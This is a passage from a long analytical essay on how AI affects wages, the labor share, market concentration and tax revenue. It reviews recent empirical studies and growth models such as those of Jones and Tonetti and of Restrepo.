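A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

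Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. Either something other than AI caused it, or employers cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, whether or not they use it now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the American gap, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence so far inconclusive.

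### The September 2026 wage reports

In September 2026 the business broadcaster CNBC reported that AI might be weakening American wage growth. Its main evidence came from Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They matched government wage data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 with a score for how many of each occupation's tasks people had performed with Anthropic's AI. An occupation counted as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. They then estimated

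log(real wage) = occupation effect + year effect + β × (exposure, from 2023 onward)

The occupation and year effects make this a difference-in-differences comparison, like Koenig's study of television. Edlich and Slok interpret the estimated β of −0.067 as 6.7 percentage points less wage growth in highly exposed jobs. The gap is cumulative, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 10 percentage points.

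The printed equation uses the score itself, but the text describes a simple split between high and low exposure. If the score enters directly, an occupation scoring 0.6 fell behind one with no AI use by only about 4%. The paper's employment coefficient for blue-collar jobs suggests this reading, because under a simple split its value of 2.0 would mean that employment in exposed jobs had grown more than sevenfold.

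Only 11 occupations met the threshold for high exposure, according to an account of the CNBC story by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). Edlich and Slok's most striking result, a 24.3% loss for service workers, is based on about 22 service occupations, few of which can be highly exposed. They advise caution about this result.

Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are holding down pay instead of cutting staff, but their data do not establish that firms have avoided cutting staff. They found no significant effect on employment, but their estimate is compatible with anything from a 21% fall to an 11% rise. The results also depend on which measure of AI exposure they chose. Slok wrote in Apollo's *AI Exposure Alarming in Name, Shaky in Substance* (2026) that there is no consensus on what exposure means, because some measures rate what AI could do and others count what people use it for.

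A more detailed study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), also found lower pay. It followed 431 occupations in 37 knowledge-intensive American industries from 2018 to 2025, compared occupations within the same industry and year, and adjusted for remote work. Median hourly pay fell 4.9% in occupations near the top of the range of AI exposure relative to those near the bottom, with no detectable change in employment.

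Pay for new jobs fell further. In data from Revelio Labs, the same difference in exposure was associated with an 8.7% fall in advertised wages and a 10.8% fall in starting wages. The falls were largest in junior jobs, including those held by people over 40. These results conflict with ADP's payroll records, where young recruits' starting pay shows no relation to exposure. Revelio estimates many starting wages from job ads, visa applications and self-reported salaries, whereas ADP records what employers pay. This difference does not fully explain the conflict, because the advertised wages are not estimates.

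Azar and colleagues also found that workers in exposed occupations became less likely to move directly from one employer to another. The rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Workers with fewer outside offers have less power to demand a raise, which could explain why pay in these occupations fell behind while workers kept their jobs.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. Daron Acemoglu told CNBC that he had seen no convincing evidence that AI had significantly affected wages in any industry or group. He nevertheless expects AI to affect American pay more than job numbers, because Americans change jobs easily and have a weak safety net. In the Bank of Canada's model, AI affects jobs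 before pay.

### Could everyone else be getting a raise?

In most of these studies, pay in the jobs that AI helps has either not moved or fallen behind, so schools and hospitals have not had to match higher wages, as they would under the Baumol effect. The drop in job changes would also weaken the effect. American wages and salaries overall also fell 0.4% after inflation in the year to June 2026.

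However, comparing exposed workers with others can't detect a raise that everyone receives. If AI lifted all pay by 3%, pay growth would not differ between the two groups. If cheaper software left customers with more to spend on restaurants and nursing, pay there could rise by 5% while programmers' pay stood still. The comparison would show programmers 5% behind, just as if their pay had been cut. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute raised this objection to the Apollo study and also considers its sample too small to be convincing.

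Any general raise would also have been too small so far to distinguish from ordinary wage growth and inflation. The 11 Danish occupations account for about 20% of the country's working hours and earnings. If everyone in them saved 3% of their time and the whole gain eventually spread across all Danish workers, average pay would rise by about 0.6%.

The gains may be larger now. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that the share of American workers who use AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard's pay records end in December 2024, before most of that increase.

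## Model economies where machines do most tasks

Payroll records come from economies where people still do most of the work, so economists have to build models to study what would happen to pay if machines did most of it. The results of the leading models differ sharply. Possible outcomes range from workers receiving all of the economy's income to workers receiving almost none.

### Output and the scarcest task

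Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe an economy that has to complete a fixed list of tasks:

output = Z × (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i done and αᵢ is its importance. Σ sums over all tasks, Z covers productivity gains that affect every task equally, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another.

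In a simple case, σ is 0.5 and there are two equally important tasks. Leaving out the constants, output is 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). With 100 units of each task, output is 50. Doing ten times as much of one task raises output to about 91, and doing an infinite amount raises it only to 100, because output can't exceed the amount of the scarcer task.

People or machines can do each task, and employers choose whichever costs less per unit. A machine takes over when

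r / ψₖ ≤ w / ψₗ

where r is the hourly cost of the machine, w is the hourly wage, and ψₖ and ψₗ are the amounts that the machine and the worker get done in an hour. If a $20 machine does 10 units and a $30 worker does 12, the machine costs $2 a unit and the worker $2.50, so the employer automates. Higher wages therefore speed up automation even if machines do not improve.

When a business switches a task from people to machines, the two cost about the same, so the switch adds almost nothing to productivity at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the gap has been at least 3 percentage points a year in every American industry they studied. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since then.

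These estimates depend on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each year. If the true rate of automation was half what its answers imply, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The value of σ has better support. If tasks complement each other, an input that becomes very cheap should take a smaller share of income. This has happened to computers, whose share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although chips became far more powerful. Jones, in the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), cites the decline as a reason to doubt that AI must end up with all the income. AI could be used widely and still be so cheap that people spend little on it.

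### What infinite software would be worth

Suppose AI made some tasks free and unlimited and changed nothing else. If those tasks used to account for a share s of GDP, then

output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive labor, which they put at a third of GDP, or half of what workers earn.

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive labor |
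|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, infinite output in a small sector raises income by about that sector's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of GDP, so Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that infinite software would make people "just 2% richer". At σ = 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than half as large.

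The calculation covers only the tasks that software does today. Much better software would also take over tasks that people do, and Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to machines taking over new tasks. The 2% is a good estimate of the gain from better versions of existing programs, but it isn't an upper limit on what AI that writes software could add.

### Wages while people are the bottleneck

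The 19% gain from infinite cognitive labor assumes that the replaced workers do nothing else. Pay depends heavily on whether they find other work. Suppose cognitive workers, physical workers and machines each receive a third of GDP, the two groups of workers are the same size, and σ is 0.3. AI then makes cognitive labor free.

| What the replaced workers do | Change in GDP | Change in a physical worker's pay | Change in average pay, counting people without work |
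|---|---|---|---|
| Find no other work | +19% | +78% | −11% |
| Move into physical work, with no new machinery | +48% | −63% | −63% |
| Move into physical work, and machinery doubles too | +138% | +78% | +78% |

In the first row, nobody can replace the physical workers, just as nobody could replace the ten judges of the $100 report. In the second, newcomers crowd into their jobs, and because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, most of the gain goes to the owners of the scarce machines. Pay would fall less in practice, because employers would give some tasks back to such cheap workers. In the third row, investment catches up and everyone gains. A human bottleneck therefore raises pay only if few people can do the work, or if machinery grows along with the number who do it.

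Jones also applies the weak-links argument to single occupations. Automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay, which he thinks happened to radiologists, while automating all of them lowers it, which he expects to happen to Uber drivers. Radiologists are a poor example because their raises came more from a restricted supply of radiologists than from AI.

### Growth of 2.5%, or an explosion

Jones and Tonetti then let automation lead to further automation. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines faster than it improves people, and the better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research.

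They used this model to project growth under two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. In a newer run of the fast version, which Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The infinite income is not a forecast, because it results from the model leaving out some limit, such as land or energy.

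Historical evidence favors the slower-growth scenario. American income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, and neither electricity nor the computer changed that rate for long. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses this record and weak links to argue that AI will add little to growth for many years.

The labor share depends on what finally happens to the last human tasks. These are the endings of the slow version:

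| The last human tasks | Growth in the long run | Labor share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines never learn 3% of tasks | falls to 0.5% a year | 100% |
| Human tasks shrink toward zero but never run out | rises very slowly, toward 19% a year | about 64% |
| Machines learn every task | explodes | 0% |

In the first ending, workers receive all income because machine-made output becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it. Everyone works in the few remaining human tasks, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at them, as it does in Baumol's economy of goods and concerts. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from the next few decades of growth figures which one the economy is on.

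### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests it might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

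Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work in this model. If people kept some of it to themselves, its value would rise as compute grew, until it paid to use compute for it. After that, a person is worth the compute that would replace them:

wage = A × C

A is the value of what one unit of compute produces, and C is the number of units needed to match the worker. People in supplementary work that employers have not automated earn less than A × C, because otherwise an employer would automate it.

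A small example shows how wages reach this level. Suppose 100 workers can either plan or build, and that

output = $80,000 × √(planning × building)

One computer can plan as much as one person, but it takes four computers, running robots, to build as much as one person.

| Computers | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 million | $40,000 | 100% |
| 100 | $8 million | $40,000 | 50% |
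| 400 | $16 million | $80,000 | 50% |
| 1,600 | $40 million | $80,000 | 20% |
| 16,000 | $328 million | $80,000 | 2.4% |

The first 100 computers take over the planning, and workers move into building at the same wage. Between 100 and 400 computers, people do all the building and computers do all the planning. Building becomes the bottleneck, and the wage doubles. By then a computer adds only $20,000 of output, so the four computers needed to replace a builder cost $80,000, the same as the builder. Robots meet any further demand for building, and the wage never rises again. Output keeps growing, so the labor share falls toward zero even though workers earn twice what they did before computers.

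Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI, as long as labor and compute are the only scarce inputs. Workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their total wages in the AI economy must be at least as high.

The proof shows that workers as a group don't lose, but individual workers still can. If half the workers in the example could only plan, they would each earn $20,000, the price of one computer, while the builders earned $80,000. The average of $50,000 would still be above the original $40,000. The builders' advantage also depends on physical work staying harder for machines than planning. If robots improved until one computer could match a builder, everyone would earn $40,000 again.

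### Workers who start from today's economy

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, doubt that AGI would benefit workers. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already earn more because machines do part of the work, so the fair comparison is between partial and full automation.

In the example of planners and builders, suppose there are already 1,600 computers, but nobody has yet worked out how to make robots build. The 100 builders are so scarce that they earn $160,000 each. When the robots arrive, output rises from $32 million to $40 million, but the wage halves to $80,000, which is still more than workers earned before computers.

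Pay for a skill can also fall in Restrepo's model. If new abilities arrive when compute is already plentiful, pay drops suddenly once machines learn the skill's last task. If compute is the scarce input, employers automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. Restrepo therefore disagrees with Thompson and colleagues mostly about which path is more likely. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture that varies by task.

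Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that people want the same mix of products however rich they become. If richer households insisted on human providers for services such as health care and education, the labor share would not fall to zero. Restrepo had already argued that enough compute could make up for any missing human touch, asking whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it was not human. This argument is persuasive for diagnosis but less so for sport, where, as Thompson and colleagues point out, spectators pay partly to see human struggle.

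Average wages may also fail to reflect a decline in work. In the model in Edhan and Hellman's *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labor income can shrink as machines approach full automation because there are fewer human jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs stays level or rises. Similarly, the firm that hired five recruits instead of twenty saw its average salary rise.

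### Does the last human task hold anything up?

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still do some tasks for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. The blogger at Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. The blogger concedes that people might keep doing dementia care and sport, but says growth doesn't need them.

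Jones and Tonetti's model and Restrepo's can predict opposite labor shares even when the same tasks stay human. Every task is essential in Jones and Tonetti's formula, so even a single permanent human task eventually earns workers all the income. In Restrepo's model the same task could be supplementary, and then the labor share falls to zero while people go on doing it. Nursing people with dementia is valuable, for example, but it would raise the labor share to 100% only if people paid ever more for it as everything else became cheap.

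Checking AI's work may also remain a human bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human verification as the last weak link, because even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must oversee limits total output. The software firm that ordered its developers to double their output has already relaxed human review without reverting a larger share of its code changes. Verification will be a human bottleneck only where customers, insurers or the law require people to do it, as in radiology.

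### How fast do the last tasks fall?

When human tasks shrink toward zero without ever running out, Jones and Tonetti can reduce the strength of the feedback from automation to a single number, approximately

feedback = (growth in workers' own productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth in output

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if a number that depends on this rate is above 1. That number is about (0.5 + 2.4) / 3, or just under 1, in the slow simulation, where the automation rate is 1.7%. It is about 2 in the fast simulation, where the rate is 4%.

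The slow simulation would cross the threshold if the automation rate were 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and ChatGPT's estimates of past automation aren't accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. But growth speeds up very slowly on either side of the threshold, so this uncertainty matters more for the distant future than for the next few decades, whereas a jump in the automation rate to 4% would matter within ten years.

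Critics think AI has already caused such a jump. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and attributes almost all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, whereas the slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect today's AI, so the historical rate could well be out of date. The evidence for robots by 2030 is weaker, because Bayesian Investor relies on METR's time horizons and similar tests, which cover cognitive work and mostly software, and assumes that physical work will follow.

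Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, although companies have good reason to aim research at their bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a model that separates fields of research. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks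 don't prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough. Like the critics, they differ from Jones and Tonetti mainly over speed. The six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, which the simulation assumes.

Faster automation also affects the labor share in two opposing ways. Better machines lower the price of what they produce, which raises labor's share, but machines that take over more tasks reduce it. These effects balance in Jones and Tonetti's middle ending. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the second effect is stronger, and the owners of capital end up with all the income even though tasks are poor substitutes. A low elasticity of substitution is therefore not enough to protect workers unless the takeover of tasks also slows down.

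### Is computing power scarce?

In Restrepo's wage formula, a worker's pay depends on how much compute it takes to replace them and what else that compute could do. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. By those figures, today's machines have the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and matching 8 billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times as much compute. Capacity has grown a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace reaching this level would take roughly 25 to 40 years. AI may need much less compute than a brain to do a particular job, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

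Thompson and colleagues warn that compute may grow more slowly than before. The performance of ordinary processors improved 52% a year in the decade after 1994, but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have more than made up for the slowdown so far. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but algorithms have limits too.

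Cost can also delay automation that is already possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that, for tasks computer vision can do, employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automating halved every year. The price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen much faster than that, but a vision system also costs money to install and maintain.

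Scarce land or energy could hurt workers in a way that scarce compute does not. If food and housing need land, the zone without AI must compete with data centers and power plants for it, and Restrepo's result that total wages will not fall no longer holds. He shows that wages and land rents combined would still rise, so whatever workers lost would go to landowners. Bayesian Investor expects constraints such as energy to replace human labor as the main limit on growth after 2030.

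## Who receives the gains: customers, firms, AI suppliers and governments

Each dollar that AI saves can become lower prices for customers, higher pay for staff, profit for the owners of the company using the AI, or revenue for the AI's supplier. Governments tax each of these differently.

Suppose AI takes over work that used to cost a company $1 in wages, and the AI supplier spends 10 cents on computing to do it. The table shows who receives the 90-cent gain in five kinds of market.

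| Companies that use AI | AI suppliers | Customers | Staff | Company's owners | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many rivals | Many, equally good | 90¢ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many rivals | Only one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90¢ |
| Many rivals | A leader and a runner-up | 60¢ | 0 | 0 | 30¢ |
| Only one | Many, equally good | 45¢ | 0 | 45¢ | 0 |
| Only one, with a strong union | Many, equally good | 45¢ | 15¢ | 30¢ | 0 |

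If many suppliers sell the same AI, they can charge only the 10 cents it costs them, and competing companies that use it then cut their prices until customers have the whole gain. A lone supplier can charge almost the full dollar of wages its AI saves, because a company's only alternative is to go back to paying people. If a runner-up's AI costs the same to run but saves only 70 cents of wages, the leader can charge at most 40 cents, because companies could keep 60 cents by buying the runner-up's AI for 10. The leader's 30 cents of profit is the value of its lead, as it was for the singer with the $2 recording.

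When its costs fall, a company without rivals still lowers its price somewhat, because a lower price brings in more customers. If its demand curve is a straight line, it passes on half of the saving. Its staff gain only if they can bargain for part of the rest. Where companies compete hard, there is no extra profit to bargain over, so staff get a raise only if few people can do their work, like the ten fully booked judges.

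Until the workers who used to earn the dollar find other work, most of the 90 cents is a transfer from them to whoever now receives it.

### When sales move to superstar firms

The labor share of a whole country can fall even if no company changes how it divides its income. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, showed how this can happen when a few very productive companies take a growing part of their industry's sales. In their model,

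firm's labor share = α / markup

where α is the weight of labor in production and the markup is the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. The most productive firms have low costs and usually high markups, so less of their income goes to workers. If α is 0.72, a firm with a markup of 1.2 pays 60% of its income to workers, and a superstar with a markup of 1.8 pays 40%.

If superstar firms produce 20% of the country's income, the national labor share is 56%. If customers move to them until they produce half, the share falls to 50%, though every firm still pays workers the same percentage of its income.

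Autor and colleagues tested this on American census records for 1982 to 2012. In manufacturing, workers' share of the income produced fell by 18.5 percentage points, but at the average surviving firm it fell by only 0.24 points. Almost all of the decline came from shifts in income among surviving firms, while the effects of firms closing and opening roughly canceled out. In the other five sectors studied, including retail and finance, workers' share rose at the average surviving firm.

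The result is weaker than it first appears. The average counts a ten-person workshop the same as a carmaker, and the part of the fall that Autor and colleagues attribute to movement between firms includes the effect of growing firms cutting their own labor shares. The data are therefore compatible with labor shares holding steady at thousands of small firms and falling at the largest ones. Growth of the largest firms also explains little of the fall directly. The four biggest firms' share of sales in a typical manufacturing industry rose by about 6 points over the 30 years. At the rate Autor and colleagues estimated, that predicts a drop of less than one point in payroll's share of income, which fell by 16 points.

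Weak enforcement of competition law was probably not the main cause of rising industry concentration. Productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated, and Europe saw similar trends although its authorities had acted more aggressively against large firms. Information technology may have contributed, because a large company can spread the fixed cost of software over more sales.

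### Does AI make large firms larger?

AI could favor large firms in the same way. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a dominant firm's data improves its AI agents, better agents attract more users, and the users generate more data. A large firm can also afford to run more agents. But if capable agents become cheap for everyone, a start-up could do work that used to require a large staff.

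*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) compares AI adoption, measured by the share of job ads that asked for AI skills, with changes in sales among listed companies in nearly 90 American industries. Between 2010 and 2018, the top firm's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries where adoption grew one standard deviation faster. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was close to zero. However, markups rose 4% to 5% more in the faster-adopting industries in both periods.

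Firooz and colleagues explain this with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms pay it first and take sales from other firms. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those sales back. In the model, concentration starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues put current American adoption at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall from here. The two figures are too close for that forecast to be reliable. Job ads also miss small businesses that only subscribe to a chatbot.

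In the model, markups can keep rising even as concentration falls. When AI gets cheaper, the companies that use it have lower costs and keep part of the saving, like the company in the table that keeps 45 cents.

Other studies find that large firms adopt more AI, but they do not establish that AI made those firms large. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that, outside the technology sector, companies with the deepest use of AI had about 20% more employees than those with minimal use, but it also suggests that firms that are already highly valued are more likely to adopt AI. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reports that leading firms are hiring a rising share of the AI specialists who change jobs.

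Market power may come more from making AI than from using it. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD working paper, found no significant link between market power and the use of AI that predates today's text and image generators. But it found that firms that patented AI inventions raised their markups faster, especially in information technology.

Chen and Meng argue that AI can narrow the pay gap between workers while widening inequality overall. If weak and strong workers produce similar results, employers have less reason to pay for skill, and more of the income goes to the few companies that own most of what AI can't copy, such as private data, computing power and access to customers. In their model, inequality rises when particular firms own the AI and falls when anyone can buy it cheaply. They do not claim to know which will happen.

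### A record low in 2026

American workers received 52.8% of income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since government records began in 1947, according to *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). Corporate profits reached a record 14.9% of GDP.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind these figures mostly predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and slower hiring by companies that had overhired after the pandemic. The longer record supports this view. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites government figures showing that the labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Definitions of the labor share vary, so the 2019 and 2026 levels may not be comparable.

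Wages can rise while the labor share falls, as in the earlier example where the share dropped from 60% to 50%. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy, the labor share at which wages are highest depends only on how much capital there is per hour of work. An economy whose labor share is above that level can raise wages by automating more.

They estimate that the United States and eleven other rich countries are all above it. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They calculate that the falling labor share produced 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

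These estimates depend on the unit in which they measure capital. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1% fall in the labor share changes the wage by

labor share × ln(capital per hour) − 1 percent

With a labor share of 60% and $250 of capital per hour of work, the formula gives a wage increase of 2.3%. Entering the same capital as 0.25 thousand dollars gives a fall of 1.8%. A real effect can't depend on the choice of units, so the 2.4% and 16% figures deserve little weight.

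Autor and Kausik expect workers to lose if market power causes the fall in labor's share, because a company that raises its markup pays workers a smaller share without producing more. Superstar firms can both help and hurt workers, since they are more productive but also charge higher markups. In the second quarter of 2026, American output grew 1.7% with only 0.3% more hours of work, yet pay was flat or slightly down after inflation. Market power would produce this pattern, but so would the jump in oil prices that spring and summer.

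### AI models are competitive, chips are not

Falling prices suggest strong competition among the companies that make AI models. The OECD calculates that the price of a language model of given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Over that period, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. The number offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually holds that position for only a few months.

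cep's *Competition in GenAI*, from the Centre for European Policy, a research institute, reaches a similar conclusion after earlier fearing that one winner would take most of the market. Its authors now see OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others competing, with free models that anyone can download adding to the pressure. The market looks most like the one with a leader and a runner-up, where most of the gain reaches the companies that use AI and their customers.

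The case for a winner-take-all outcome is stronger for the equipment that AI runs on. The OECD reports that in 2023 Nvidia sold 90% of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and expect to spend $660 billion in 2026, which few rivals could match. Many of these firms also develop models and sell everyday software, so they can bundle their own AI with products customers already use.

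If the supplier's 10 cents of computing includes a large profit for a chipmaker, competition among model companies does not pass that profit on to customers. Some of it also leaves the country. Net American imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to Roytburg.

Suppliers might also be able to charge more than they do. Anthropic (2025) found that the businesses building on its models were "surprisingly price-insensitive", at least for the tasks they use them for. A lone supplier could take advantage of this by raising prices, but customers with a choice might still switch to an equally good supplier that was cheaper.

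### Professionals in poorer countries

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimated how much paid time AI saves around the world. They used five samples of a million conversations each with Claude, Anthropic's AI, which Anthropic collected between January 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to an occupational task and estimates how long the task would take with and without AI. It estimates, for example, that modifying a program takes about 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. Fan and Nguyen valued the hours saved at each country's own wages and scaled up the total to include other companies' AI.

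The result is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the GDP of the 86 countries in the sample. Other assumptions about the size of the whole market give results from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The sample excludes China because Anthropic does not operate there.

The estimate is probably too high as a measure of paid time saved. It equals roughly 6% of workers' earnings. The time savings in the Danish surveys of late 2024 would raise average pay by about a tenth as much if workers received the whole gain. AI use has grown since then, but the method also counts work that nobody would have paid for. For example, it counts helping a student with coursework as 2.5 hours saved in the education sector, though most students would not have hired a tutor.

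Fan and Nguyen also built an index of how concentrated AI use is in well-paid occupations. It is zero when use is spread across the pay scale in line with employment, and near one when almost all use is in the best-paid occupations. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up less than 5% of Tanzania's workers, so farmers, shop assistants and laborers gain almost nothing directly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the index fell in 53 of 110 countries as people began using AI for more than software. It was more likely to fall where English is an official language, which Fan and Nguyen attribute to AI models being trained mostly on English text.

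These figures measure where AI saves time, not whether workers or employers receive the benefit. Poorer countries also buy AI from companies abroad. The OECD expects countries without an AI industry to become more productive but to receive only a small share of the profits from developing AI.

### Taxes on labor and the rising cost of services

Governments can lose revenue when income moves from workers to owners. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that European Union countries together tax labor income at 37% and capital income at 19.6%. At those rates, governments would collect 37 cents on a dollar of wages, but only about 18 cents on the 90-cent gain if it became profit. If the worker finds another job at the same pay, governments collect both taxes, but their revenue still grows more slowly than the economy.

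Governments also pay for health care and education, where the Baumol effect threatens to raise spending while automation holds back revenue.

Bastani and colleagues used a model of the EU economy to estimate how automation affects tax revenue and the cost of public services. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and another 2.5% of public-service tasks, and output grows by 12%. The labor share falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Because labor's tax rate is 17.4 points higher than capital's, this lowers revenue by about 0.79% of national income. Cost disease adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit, because wages rise by only 2.8% and the cost of a given public service by 1.5%. In total, the deficit rises by 0.87 points, nearly all of it from lower tax revenue.

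This assumes that governments expand public services as much as richer households would want, which is 11.3% in this scenario. The table compares this case with one in which governments provide the same services as before.

| Scenario | Change in deficit if services grow with demand | Change in deficit if services stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |
| Public services automate as fast as the private sector | +0.92 | −1.78 |
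| The amount of capital cannot grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own all new capital, and owners pay tax where they live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own all new capital, and owners pay tax where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |

A government that freezes its services saves money because the rest of the economy outgrows them. Private consumption rises by 17% while schools and hospitals provide no more than before. In the main scenario, governments could avoid a larger deficit by letting services grow by 7.3%.

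Automating public services faster makes them cheaper, but it does not shrink the deficit if the government expands them to meet demand. The extra output leads households to want more of these services, and all the extra income goes to capital, which is lightly taxed.

The effect differs greatly between countries. The deficit rises by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the gap between the two tax rates is 29 points, and by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 points.

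These estimates from Bastani and colleagues assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If benefits grew only as fast as wages, governments would save about 1.5 points, more than enough to cover the larger deficit, but pensioners would fall behind. The model also assumes that every displaced worker finds another job, so unemployment would make deficits larger.

Foreign ownership of AI suppliers matters most for how much of the gain a country keeps. If a European company pays an American AI supplier for work its own staff used to do, the supplier's profit may go entirely untaxed in Europe, and the supplier's owners spend it elsewhere.

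### What each remedy would change

Stronger competition moves profit from AI suppliers and the companies that use AI to customers. The OECD recommends making it easier to switch between AI systems and examining acquisitions and partnerships that shut out rivals. *Competition in the age of AI* notes that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups. If regulators kept a runner-up in business, a supplier that would keep all 90 cents on its own would keep only 30 cents, though displaced workers would gain only as customers.

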